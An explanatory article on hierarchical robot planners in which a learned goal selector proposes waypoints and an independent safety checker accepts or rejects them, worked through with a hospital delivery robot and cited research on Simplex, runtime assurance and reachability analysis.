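# Hierarchical planners with a learned goal selector and a separate safety checker

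## What do the goal selector, the executor and the safety checker each do?

A hierarchical planner controls a robot or vehicle in layers. The upper layer, the goal selector, chooses the next goal, and the lower layer, the executor, works out the movements needed to reach it. In many recent systems the goal selector is a neural network. It may pick good goals nearly all the time, but nobody can prove that it always will. Some engineers therefore add a safety checker, whose only job is to examine each goal before the machine acts on it and refuse it if necessary.

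The *goal selector* is the learned component that chooses a goal. The *executor* is the planner or controller that turns the goal into movement. The *safety checker* can refuse a *proposal*, which is what the goal selector submits for checking, either a goal alone or a goal with the plan for reaching it.

### One decision of a delivery robot

Suppose a robot is carrying blood samples down a hospital corridor at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/2b metres, so the robot needs 2 m and two seconds to stop. Four metres ahead, corridors branch left and right while the current one continues straight, and all three lead to the laboratory. A bed blocks the straight corridor six metres from the robot.

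The goal selector proposes a waypoint five metres ahead in the straight corridor, which is the shortest route, with the robot passing it at full speed. The waypoint is on empty floor, but the safety checker calculates that the robot would be 1 m from the bed there and would need 2 m to stop, so it rejects the proposal. The same waypoint would pass at 1.4 m/s or less, so the checker needs the planned speed as well as the position. The goal selector then proposes a waypoint in the left corridor, with clear floor beyond it and a speed suited to the turn. The checker accepts this goal, and the executor converts it into wheel speeds many times a second until the robot arrives or a newly accepted goal replaces it.

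A proposal must pass the safety check within two seconds. By then the robot will have travelled four metres, and only braking can keep it off the bed. If no proposal has passed, the *fallback* takes over, which for this robot means braking in a straight line. Many designs prepare the fallback in advance as the final part of the last accepted plan.

The checker can therefore overrule the goal selector, but not the reverse. The executor cannot replace its goal with another, though it can report that it cannot reach the one it has. The checker can reject the straight corridor, but it cannot decide whether left is better than right.

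If the executor strays from the plan the checker approved, the approval no longer covers what the robot is doing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for unmanned aircraft that closes this gap with nested checks on the task allocation, the waypoints, the guidance commands and the innermost control loop. Each check has its own monitor and its own backup.

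### Why the layers run at different speeds

Until about 1985, most researchers built mobile robots on a sense-plan-act scheme, in which sensor data fed a world model, the model fed a planner, and the robot carried out the plan. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) reports that planning was so slow that the world could change before the plan was ready. When one step failed, the robot still carried out the remaining steps in a situation they did not fit, and someone had to chase it to reach its emergency stop.

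Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture dropped plans altogether and wired sensors to motors through small state machines. These robots were fast, but there is no record of a flawless run by the most ambitious one, a soda-can collector named Herbert. Critics whom Gat quotes also objected that higher layers in subsumption override lower ones, when sometimes the lower layers should override the higher. Around 1990, at least three groups independently arrived at the same compromise, with a fast feedback controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that switches the controller from one behaviour to the next.

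*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives cycle times for one such system: milliseconds for the bottom layer, tenths of a second for the middle layer, and seconds to tens of seconds for the planner. The delivery robot travels 20 m in ten seconds of planning, 20 cm in a tenth of a second, and 1 cm in five milliseconds. The component that stops it from hitting the bed therefore has to run in or near the bottom layer, while the planner can take longer to choose the laboratory route.

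The slow layer can work slowly only because it ignores most of the detail. It plans in terms of corridors and deadlines, and the layers below handle the sonar readings. Bonasso and colleagues describe an office robot that replanned when it found a hallway blocked. If the detour was too long for its deadline, the robot gave up the goal and came back to report failure.

Safety in these robots was mostly reactive. The lowest layer of Alfred, a robot that Gat entered in a 1993 competition, always ran a routine that stopped the robot if an obstacle was very close, slowed it if one was fairly close, and otherwise sped it up gradually. The routine worked regardless of what the upper layers were doing, but it only reacted to obstacles already nearby and never checked a goal in advance.

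Gat conceded that the three-layer scheme largely ignored learning. Current systems keep the difference in speed between layers and use a trained network as the top layer. In *OASIS*, Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a policy that chooses a nearby subgoal, which stays in place for up to a fixed number of control steps. The executor below it uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory under constraints, including those for avoiding collisions, and executes only the first step. The only thing between the selector and the executor is a correction that keeps subgoals within the workspace and out of known static obstacles. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned cost model estimates the probability that a subgoal is safe, and training steers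 the goal selector towards subgoals with high estimates. This may well lead the selector to choose safe subgoals, but it doesn't add an independent component that can reject its choices. The idea of having such a component comes from a different line of work.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, were worried about factory upgrades. In one of their anecdotes, a research department improved a process on a pilot plant but never got it into the factory, because the last attempt to change the control code had brought production down. The standard protection, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the improved one, while upgrading a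 majority means that faulty output from a bug in the new code can win the vote.

The Simplex architecture lets old and new software work side by side without requiring their outputs to agree. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) describes its classic form. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler baseline controller, proven safe, serves as the backup. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches control to the baseline controller when a safety violation is imminent. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the bugs could not degrade the control.

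Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. In the example, engineers have a fast sorting routine that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not alter its items, then check in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or a timer runs out first, the slow routine sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whoever wrote the fast routine.

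Physical control lacks such a neat test, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha argues that it is enough to know that the simple controller can still handle the state that follows the command. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose newer, more complex flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can manage.

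Engineers now call the wider family of such designs *runtime assurance*. The supervised component can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

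In the delivery robot, the goal selector corresponds to Simplex's advanced controller, the fallback to its baseline controller, and the safety checker to its decision module. The executor falls within what Mehmood and colleagues draw as a single box, the machine plus its low-level controller. *GURU* (2026) similarly applies Simplex across a whole hierarchy, with learned agents above, validated algorithms below and a rules engine deciding between them. Unlike the original Simplex, which switches controllers, the robot's checker refuses a goal and can wait for a better one.

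### What separation buys

The argument for a separate checker is a short proof, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) present as a theorem in *Synergistic Simplex*. Their system carries out either an action that the checker has approved or the checker's own override. Actions from the learned layer are safe because they need the checker's approval, and the checker is assumed to approve only safe actions. Overrides are safe because the system starts in a state from which a safe override exists, and each override leads to another such state. The proof also depends on the checking software working within the conditions for which its designers validated it.

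None of these assumptions concerns the learned component, so the theorem holds even if that component is badly trained or replaced. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't need to repeat it when the controller changes. This is probably the only kind of strict guarantee currently available for a neural network with millions of parameters.

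The theorem guarantees only safety. A delivery robot whose selector proposes nothing but blocked corridors will brake every time, which satisfies the theorem but delivers no samples. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. The burden of proof also shifts to the checker and the fallback. Sha writes that engineers must still verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have allowed for. Mehmood and colleagues add that a provably safe baseline controller is hard to build for many systems.

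### What it costs

A checker relies on a model of how the machine moves, so its verdicts can be wrong when the model is. The delivery robot's checker assumes braking at 1 m/s². On a wet floor that allows only 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 4 m, and the checker's approvals no longer guarantee that the robot can stop in time. Models also leave things out. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) used a formally verified monitor that described waypoints relative to the vehicle. Its model didn't include where the road ended, so they had to add a second monitor to check this.

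The checker also needs its own way of detecting obstacles, so that it doesn't also miss a bed that the goal selector's cameras miss. Bansal and colleagues build on a detector that uses lidar (a laser range sensor) and a classical algorithm instead of a neural network. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. At greater distances the guarantee covers only taller obstacles, which limits how fast the vehicle may safely drive. The detector can establish that something is there but not what it is. In the earlier version of the system, the only override was a full stop, which the authors acknowledge could seriously reduce performance even when the learned part had made no mistake.

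Someone must also define "safe", and the obvious definition is seldom enough. For the F-16 system, Hobbs and colleagues report that preventing collisions ranked third among the requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The automatic recovery must not start during landing or mid-air refuelling. Similarly, a hospital robot whose only safety rule is to touch nothing could still park in front of a fire door.

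### Safe states, dead ends and mistaken verdicts

The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies every safety constraint. If d is the distance to the bed and the only constraint is not to hit it, the safe set is every combination of position and speed with d greater than zero.

That is too generous, because some of these states are already lost. A *dead end* is a state that violates nothing yet but from which a violation can no longer be avoided. Driving straight at the bed, the robot is in a dead end whenever v² > 2bd. At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the bed, it has touched nothing, but full braking will still bring it into the bed at 1 m/s. A checker that tested only for contact would approve this state, so it has to test for dead ends too. (Hobbs and colleagues use the words differently: their "constraint set" is the safe set as defined here, and they reserve "safe set" for states that a suitable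 controller can keep free of violations for all time.)

The checker can make two kinds of mistake. In a *false acceptance*, it passes an unsafe proposal. For instance, it might approve driving straight down the corridor at full speed because the bed's frame is too low for the lidar to detect. In a *false rejection*, it refuses a safe proposal. If the designers add half a metre to every stopping distance to cover sensor errors, the checker will refuse a full-speed waypoint with 2.3 m of clear floor beyond it, although 2 m is enough to stop. A wider margin generally reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

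False rejections matter because people may respond by switching off the safety checker, which leaves them without its protection against collisions. In a study of the F-16 system that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Lift doors can err towards false rejections, since a door that reopens for nobody causes a delay of only a few seconds.

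### No safe goal, or none found in time

The robot brakes when every proposal has failed. This can happen because beds block all three corridors and no safe waypoint exists. It can also happen when the left corridor is free, if the goal selector does not suggest it or the checker does not finish checking it before the two seconds run out. The robot's log may look the same in both cases, with some rejections followed by a stop.

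Rejections alone cannot establish that no safe goal exists. After the checker rejects three waypoints, a fourth might still be safe, or one of the three might be safe at half the speed. To show that there is no safe goal, the system must check every candidate on a finite list or prove that a whole region contains none, and even then the checker may have wrongly rejected the only safe one. Lin and colleagues' recovery method has this problem. It looks for a safe state to return to by sampling control actions close to the last safe one, and it can miss such a state if the sampling range is too narrow. They suggest steering toward the nearest waypoint instead.

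The robot's immediate response can be the same in both cases, because a late answer is as useless to a moving robot as a wrong one, but the remedies differ. If all the corridors are blocked, more computing will not help, and the robot has to wait, turn back or call someone to move a bed. If the search ran out of time, a better selector, a faster checker or a lower speed would have helped. At 1 m/s, the robot needs only half a metre to stop and has five and a half seconds, instead of two, to find the left corridor.

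## How does a learned selector choose goals that the executor can reach?

The hospital robot has two seconds to find a waypoint that passes the safety check, so it helps if the goal selector proposes sensible ones from the start. A goal is *reachable* if the executor can get the robot there, from its present position and speed, in the time available. A waypoint can pass the safety check but be unreachable. For example, a patch of clear floor one metre to the robot's left is safe, but a robot moving forward at 2 m/s on wheels that cannot slide sideways will be past it before it can turn.

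A neural network has to learn in training what the executor can do. How well it learns this depends on what information it receives, what kind of goal it outputs and what its designers reward.

### Choosing subgoals for a symbolic planner

A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of discrete actions that leads to a goal, which can take minutes or hours on large problems. In *Goal Reasoning by Selecting Subgoals with Deep Q-Learning*, Núñez-Molina, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) tried to shorten this search with a learned goal selector. They worked with video games, including a version of Boulder Dash in which the player breaks through boulders, collects at least nine gems and walks to an exit. The levels contain more than nine gems, so a planner working alone has to decide which gems to collect, in what order, and how to reach each one. In their system, a neural network chooses the next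 gem, and the planner only has to find a way to reach it.

The network receives the layout of the level with one candidate gem marked. It outputs a single number, which estimates how many steps the player will need to fetch that gem, collect whatever else is still required and reach the exit. The selector scores every gem in this way and picks the one with the lowest number. Nobody knows the true totals, so the researchers used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network's later estimates serve to correct its earlier ones. If the planner needs ℓ steps to reach gem g from state s, and the game is then in state s′, the corrected estimate is

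L(s, g) = ℓ + min L(s′, g′),

where the minimum runs over the subgoals g′ available in s′. A nearby gem therefore scores badly if it leaves the player a long way from the others. Subgoals that the player cannot reach, or that kill the player, count as 100 steps. If the planner finds no way to the chosen gem during play, it reports this and the selector offers its next-best choice.

The system solved all nine Boulder Dash test levels in under two seconds each, with plans about 23% longer than those the planner found alone. Alone, the planner could not solve two of the levels within an hour under any of its three settings. In another game, the planner alone took at most a little over a second with its fastest setting, so the selector could save very little time.

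The system did poorly in the third game, where the player travels by catapult and a wrong choice can drop them in water or strand them where they can reach neither another catapult nor the exit. It completed 16% of attempts on average, compared with 7% when subgoals were picked at random. The planner alone solved all five standard levels in under 0.2 seconds each. Within the system, the planner could confirm that the player could get to a catapult, but only the network's estimate was used to avoid a fatal flight. A separate safety checker is meant to fill this kind of gap.

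### Recommending waypoints to a controller

When a robot crosses a crowded floor, any point on the floor could be a subgoal. In *Where to go next* (Brito, Everett and colleagues, 2021), the robot's model predictive controller planned only two seconds ahead, while the final goal could be much farther off. In one example, the controller aimed straight at the final goal and the robot collided with an oncoming agent. When a learned selector supplied waypoints, the robot began to move aside early enough to avoid the agent.

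Their selector receives the robot's position relative to the goal, its heading, size and reference speed, and the position, velocity and size of the other agents. It outputs a displacement from the robot's current position, and the controller steers towards the end point. The displacement must be shorter than the distance the robot could cover at top speed within the controller's horizon. For the hospital robot, with a top speed of 2 m/s and the same two-second horizon, this would allow waypoints up to 4 m away. The limit excludes goals that are too distant, but it doesn't depend on how sharply the robot can turn, so it would allow the patch of floor to the robot's left.

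The selector has to learn from the controller which goals the controller can reach. Earlier researchers had trained such selectors with an idealised controller that no real robot could use, whereas Brito and colleagues trained theirs with the real controller in the loop. They first aimed the controller at the final goal and taught the selector to copy the end point of each two-second trajectory, so the selector's first examples were all points that the controller had planned to reach. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 3 for reaching the goal and penalties of 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step.

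A further test used 200 random simulated scenarios in which 80% of the other agents cooperated in avoiding collisions. The controller alone failed in 13% of runs with six agents and in 22% with eight or ten. With the learned selector it did not fail at all, but successful runs took about 13 seconds instead of 11. The simulations contained no walls or furniture. If the controller found no solution in time, the robot slowed down, but the selector received no signal that this had happened and could recommend a similar waypoint again.

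### One decision in OASIS

OASIS, the navigation system by Hajizadeh and colleagues, adds this missing message. Its selector takes 89 numbers as input. Two give the position of the final goal relative to the robot, and two give the robot's forward and turning speeds. Another 84 describe up to twelve obstacles, nearest first, with seven numbers for each: its relative position and velocity (two numbers each), its clearance from the robot, whether it moves, and whether that slot is in use. The last number indicates how well the controller handled the previous subgoal.

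The network outputs a pair of numbers η between −1 and 1, one for forward or backward and one for left or right. The system turns them into a waypoint g with the formula

g = p + 1.35 · R(θ) · η / max(1, ‖η‖),

where p is the robot's position in metres and R(θ) rotates the displacement from the robot's own point of view onto the map. An output of (0.5, 0) gives a waypoint 67.5 cm straight ahead. An output of (1, 1) gives one 1.35 m away, diagonally ahead to the left, because the division stops the displacement from exceeding the maximum. The controller receives the waypoint once the system has corrected it for workspace limits and static obstacles. Near the end of the trip, if no static obstacle is in the way, the system uses the final goal instead.

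The controller pursues each waypoint for at most four 0.1-second steps. The robot's top speed is 1.05 m/s, so it travels at most 42 cm in that time, and the selector usually replaces a distant waypoint long before the robot reaches it. At each step, the controller plans 1.5 seconds of motion that brings the robot towards the waypoint without excessive or jerky acceleration. The plan must stay within the robot's speed and acceleration limits and must not overlap any obstacle's predicted position, assuming that obstacles keep their current velocity.

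The controller also applies a *barrier constraint*, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The smallest distance allowed between their centres is the sum of their radii plus a 6 cm margin. Let h be the square of the actual distance between the centres minus the square of this smallest distance. The robot keeps its margin as long as h is not negative. The constraint lets h shrink at a rate of at most 3.2h per second, so the robot has to slow down as the gap closes. If the robot, which has a radius of 25 cm, heads straight for a stationary obstacle of the same size, the constraint allows speeds of up to 1.1 m/s at a gap of 50 cm, 0.4 m/s at 20 cm and zero at 6 cm.

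Since the controller sets the robot's acceleration and not its speed, it needs a version of the constraint in which acceleration appears:

ḧ + 6.4ḣ + 10.24h ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes. In theory, a robot that starts within the approach limit and always satisfies this inequality will stay within the limit. In OASIS the inequality is strict only for the step that the robot is about to execute. For later steps the controller may violate it at a high cost, because strict constraints throughout could leave it with no solution. The theory also assumes continuous control, while this controller updates ten times a second. The barrier therefore makes collisions less likely but does not rule them out.

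When the solver still finds no acceptable motion, the controller tries to solve a recovery problem that keeps the geometric collision constraints, and brakes if this fails too. Hajizadeh and colleagues note that the barrier's guarantee covers neither step.

The selector receives a signal about these failures when it chooses its next waypoint. The signal is 1 if the solver succeeded at every step since the last choice, 0 if it failed at least once, and −1 if there have been no steps yet, as at the start of a trip. A failure counts even if the recovery worked. The signal is crude because it doesn't show how many times the solver failed or which obstacle was responsible. It also leaves every waypoint available, unlike designs that mask rejected goals. But it needs no extra optimisation, and it gives the network, which has no memory of its own, some information about earlier failures.

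The reward also reflects solver failures. The selector is rewarded for making progress and arriving, and penalized for taking time, using large accelerations or colliding. It loses up to a further 0.5 depending on the share of steps on which the solver failed, and up to 1 depending on the share that ended in emergency braking. These deductions affect the selector only during training, whereas it receives the signal on every trip.

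### What the signal adds

Hajizadeh and colleagues tested OASIS in simulation, with 100 trips in each of five scenarios. The table compares the success rates of OASIS, the same system without the signal, and the barrier-constrained controller aimed directly at the final goal.

| Scenario | Static obstacles | Moving obstacles | OASIS | No signal | No selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal mixed | 3 | 3 | 96% | 88% | 82% |
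| Static slalom | 6 | 0 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense, six moving | 4 | 6 | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Dense, seven moving | 4 | 7 | 56% | 39% | 43% |
| Noisy sensing and motion | 3 | 4 | 77% | 74% | 61% |
| All five | | | 77.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |

The selector did not help when nothing moved. It improved most on the controller alone when sensing was noisy, and the signal mattered most in the densest scenario.

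For OASIS and the version without the signal, the table shows the best of three training runs. The averages over all three runs are a fairer comparison, and they give nearly the same result, 76.47% with the signal and 69.87% without it. The worst run with the signal (75.8%) also beat the best run without it (70.6%), so the difference is probably real, although three runs are not many. A version with neither the signal nor the deduction for solver failures averaged 71.60%, so the deduction alone did not help. Perhaps the selector could not learn much from a penalty for events it could not observe directly. Nobody tested the signal without the deduction, so it is unknown whether the signal would be enough by itself.

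With the signal, the solver failed on 3.94% of its calls instead of 4.51%. Collisions, which include leaving the test area, fell from 25.0% of trips to 19.2%. Another version kept the signal and the deduction but dropped the barrier constraint. Its solver failed on only 2.75% of calls, yet 30.8% of its trips ended in a collision. A problem with fewer constraints is easier to solve, but the solution may be more dangerous. A 1 from the controller therefore means only that the executor found a motion at every step. This gives the selector some evidence that the goal was reachable, but very little that it was safe.

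Even with the barrier and the signal, nearly one trip in five ended in a collision. Hajizadeh and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to dense traffic, the robot's limited ability to manoeuvre and poor predictions of where obstacles would go. They have not yet tried OASIS on a physical robot.

### Why safe goals can still cause trouble

Suppose the hospital robot's selector proposes a waypoint just beyond a door in the left corridor, and the map wrongly shows the door as open. The floor at the waypoint is clear and the planned speed is low, so a checker that checks only the waypoint accepts it. The executor drives up to the door and stops. The robot has hit nothing, but the blood samples are no closer to the laboratory, and the selector may well propose the same waypoint again. The robot has also stopped in a place that the checker did not assess, perhaps across the path of an approaching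 bed. A waypoint can also be unsafe because it is easy to reach, like the one a metre from the bed in the straight corridor, which the robot could easily reach at full speed.

Training can encourage a selector to choose unreachable goals. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a common technique called hindsight relabelling. If a robot sets out for a distant room and gets stuck in the corridor, the training program changes the record so that the corridor appears to have been the goal. This helps the executor learn how to reach the corridor, but it makes the selector's bad choice look like a success. Hwang and colleagues argue that the selector then keeps choosing ineffective subgoals and needs many more decisions to complete a task, which makes it harder to determine which decisions contributed to the result.

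In this method, the selector receives the full reward for a subgoal only if the executor gets within a set distance of it. If the executor fails, the training program records a reward of zero and ends the episode, so the selector also loses any later rewards. The program separately records the last waypoint the robot reached and the reward collected by then. If a robot were sent to a room and got stuck in the corridor, the selector would learn that the corridor was a workable subgoal and the room was not.

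The method also changes the route to each subgoal. It divides the map into cells, finds the shortest path between them and adds weight to entering cells where earlier attempts failed. The usual setting multiplies a cell's weight by five times its failure rate, but never by less than one. The weight stays the same for a cell where 20% of attempts failed and triples for one where 60% failed. The robot takes a detour if a reasonable one exists and otherwise goes through the difficult cell.

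A selector that loses so much by failing could become too cautious to discover anything new. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a separate exploration policy, which divides its choices equally between the final goal, the selector's current favourite and the least-visited part of the map. (Exploration of this kind would need additional safeguards on a physical robot.)

They tested the method on nine simulated tasks, seven with a four-legged robot in a maze and two with a robot arm. Overall, it did better than the seven earlier methods they compared it with. In a maze with one narrow passage, it reached 60% success after 432 training episodes, about the same as the best competitor's 425. The benefit was clearer in a larger maze where the robot had to fetch a key before going to the goal. The method reached 60% success there after 1,658 episodes, and neither of the two competitors in this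 comparison reached that rate. In a harder version with two keys, the trained selector needed only three decisions, one for each key and one for the goal. When the researchers restored hindsight relabelling for the selector, it failed to learn this task.

All this helps a selector choose goals that the executor can reach, and some of the failures it learns from are collisions. But the method scores both hitting a wall and walking too slowly as zero, so the selector cannot learn to treat one as worse than the other.

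### Subgoals that only look reachable

Some selectors search for subgoals inside a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) studied one called LeWorldModel in *Mind the Gap*. LeWorldModel compresses each camera image into a list of numbers. A planner tries many action sequences in the model and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Predictions become less reliable further into the future, so the researchers added an upper layer that plans in longer moves and passes subgoals to the original planner, which they left unchanged.

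In PushT, one of the tasks Caselli and colleagues tested, the planner must push a T-shaped block to a target position. When the goal was 50 steps away, the original planner succeeded in 52.7% of trials, but success fell to 38.7% with the upper layer's subgoals. To find out which layer caused the failures, they replaced those subgoals with real future states from recorded demonstrations, and success rose to 73.3%. The gap of about 35 points is approximate, because the lower figure comes from the main benchmark and the higher one from a separate diagnostic test, but it suggests that the choice of subgoals caused most of the failures. The lower planner still failed in about a quarter of trials even when its subgoals had been reached in the demonstrations.

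The upper layer's search can give the lower planner a badly wrong subgoal even when the model predicts that the plan will end almost perfectly. Caselli and colleagues measured how far the predicted states were from the recorded ones in plans of two long moves. With moves taken from the recordings, the error was 0.081 after the first move and 0.216 after the second. With moves chosen by the search, it was 0.347 after the first and only 0.011 after the second. The lower planner then received the inaccurate intermediate state as its subgoal. A more powerful search may make this worse, because it has more chances to find a flaw in the model.

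Caselli and colleagues raised success at 50 steps to 48.7% by restricting the search to moves similar to those in the training data. Success reached 64.0% when the system also planned its subgoals once at the start and kept to them instead of repeatedly choosing new ones. An early plan is useful only while its later subgoals are still accurate. For goals 75 steps away, keeping to the original subgoals gave 22.0% success, compared with 32.7% for the restricted search with regular replanning and 18.0% without the upper layer.

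These figures are for a small model, using the best planner settings found for each method. Caselli and colleagues point out that another group reported much better results on PushT with a larger model. On a second task, moving a cube, the upper layer helped even without the restriction, raising success at 75 steps from the original planner's 53.3% to 66.7%.

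## How does the checker decide whether a proposed goal is safe?

A goal the executor can reach may still be dangerous, so the safety checker has to examine the goal itself, the route to it, and whether the system can stay safe after it arrives.

Suppose the hospital robot has turned into the left corridor, where a closed fire door stands 4 m ahead. The goal selector proposes a waypoint 3 m ahead, which the robot would cross at 1.6 m/s. The floor is clear at the waypoint and along the route to it, so the goal and the route both pass their checks. But the robot needs 1.28 m to stop from that speed, and the door is only 1 m past the waypoint, so the robot would hit the door even if it braked as hard as it could from the waypoint.

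### The acceptance rule

The checker cannot know exactly where the robot will be, because sensors and wheels are imprecise. It therefore works with the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the system could be in at a given time, allowing for bounded errors and disturbances. Let R_k be the reachable set k steps from now and S the safe set. Let B be the *backup set*, a part of the safe set in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the hospital robot, B consists of standing still anywhere it can safely remain. The checker accepts a proposal lasting N steps only if

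R_k ⊆ S for every k from 0 to N, and R_N ⊆ B.

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely within", so the checker rejects a goal if even one possible state is outside the safe set. The N steps include the braking at the end, even though the robot will usually receive a new goal before it has to brake.

In the corridor, only the distance along a straight line matters. Suppose the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 10 cm in either direction, and the proposal is now to pass the waypoint at 1.3 m/s and then brake. Stopping takes 0.845 m, so the robot should come to rest at 3.845 m, and its true position will be between 3.745 m and 3.945 m. That whole interval is short of the door at 4 m, so the checker accepts the proposal. At 1.4 m/s the robot should stop at 3.98 m, but the interval extends to 4.08 m, so the checker rejects the proposal. The checker accepts if 3 + v²/2 + 0.1 < 4,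 which means any speed v below about 1.34 m/s.

The interval keeps the same width because the only error is in the starting position. If the robot's speed could also be off by 5 cm/s, the uncertainty would grow as it drove. At 1.3 m/s, the robot takes 3.6 seconds to pass the waypoint and stop, so the speed error would widen the interval by 18 cm on each side. The robot might then travel as far as 4.125 m, and the checker would have to reject this plan too. Reachable sets often grow over time like this, which makes long plans harder to approve than short ones.

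### Looking a fixed time ahead

The simplest check predicts the system's path for a fixed time and rejects the proposal if the path touches anything. It assumes that the prediction is accurate and that no later collision becomes unavoidable before the prediction ends. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 m in 0.8 seconds and needs about 12 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². A check that predicts only 0.8 seconds ahead can therefore approve a proposal when the car is already too close to a stationary lorry to stop. A longer prediction helps, but requiring the plan to end in the backup set removes the problem, provided the other assumptions hold. Reachable sets account for the inaccuracy of a single predicted path.

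### Reachable sets from recorded motion

Engineers usually compute reachable sets from equations that describe the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses recorded data instead, so that the method would work for robots whose equations are unknown. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues gave each simulated robot random commands in an empty space and recorded 500 time steps of its motion. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then acts as the goal selector and proposes a short sequence of actions, covering 0.8 seconds for a small wheeled robot called Turtlebot and 1.1 seconds for a four-rotor drone.

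The checker starts from the robot's current state, which it treats as exact. At each step it fits a linear model to the recorded data and uses the model to move the reachable set forward. It then enlarges the set to allow for mismatch between the model and the data, random disturbances, and states that fall between the recorded ones. This last allowance is Lδ/2 in each direction, where δ limits how far any state and action can be from the nearest recorded example, and L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how sharply the robot's response can change between nearby states. If δ is 10 cm and L is 1, the allowance is 5 cm.

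Each reachable set is a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape with flat sides. It contains every point you can reach by starting at its centre and adding a fixed set of vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Computers can move, stretch and add zonotopes with little computation. To test for a collision, the checker solves a small optimisation problem whose answer is at most 1 if the reachable set overlaps an obstacle and greater than 1 if it doesn't.

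If a set overlaps an obstacle, the checker adjusts the planned actions to move the two apart and computes the sets again. It approves the plan only if every set is clear of obstacles and the robot has stopped by the end. If it cannot find such a plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which also ends in a stop.

Selim and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe under this procedure. As with Simplex, the proof doesn't depend on the learned policy or on the neural networks that help it plan ahead.

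In simulation, the Turtlebot and the four-rotor drone never collided with anything when using the checker, compared with collisions in 48% and 59% of runs under a policy trained without it. For a six-rotor drone in steady wind, collisions fell from 63% of runs to zero. The checker also raised the share of runs that reached the goal, from 42% to 57% for the Turtlebot and from 54% to 76% for the four-rotor drone. The remaining 43% of Turtlebot runs ended without the robot reaching its goal or colliding, presumably because time ran out. Planning and checking took 72 milliseconds on average for the six-rotor drone, within its 100-millisecond time step.

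These results depend on the obstacles never moving, the robot perceiving them all perfectly, and the robot always being able to brake to a stop and stay there. These conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than in a hospital. The researchers also had to estimate L from the recorded data. They found by experiment that 500 steps were enough and left a formal analysis to future work. If the estimate of L is too low, the reachable sets may be too small and the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers only the moments at which the checker computes a set, and a drone flying at 5 m/s moves half a metre between them.

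The wet floor is a problem here too, since data recorded on dry floors would make the hospital robot's reachable sets too small. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) updates the reachable sets with new measurements as the system runs, and includes a real-world experiment. These updates should help with gradual changes such as worn tyres, but less with a wet patch that the robot first encounters while braking, because the useful measurements arrive too late.

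### Checking all actions at once

Selim and colleagues' checker has to recompute the reachable sets every time it adjusts a plan. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* by computing one reachable set for all available actions and tracking which part of the set each action leads to.

Suppose the hospital robot's position in two seconds will be 3 + 0.5α + 0.1β metres. The robot chooses α, the disturbance β is outside its control, and both lie between −1 and 1. If there is an obstacle at 3.2 m, the checker uses the worst case, β = 1, and calculates that α must be below 0.2. If the policy proposes α = 0.6, the checker can replace it with a value just under 0.2 without computing another reachable set. Kochdumper and colleagues use *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow terms such as α²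 or the product of two actions. These shapes can curve, so they fit the path of a steering car more closely than ordinary zonotopes. Unlike the method based on recorded motion, this one requires equations for how the system moves.

The researchers tested the checker on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. A learned driving policy collided in ten without the checker and in none with it. With the checker, the policy also reached its goal slightly more often, in 1,925 scenarios instead of 1,907. The checker allowed for every position that other vehicles could reach while obeying the traffic rules, so a driver who ran a red light could fall outside the guarantee. Few of the scenarios were dangerous for this policy, which was safe in 99.5% of them without the checker.

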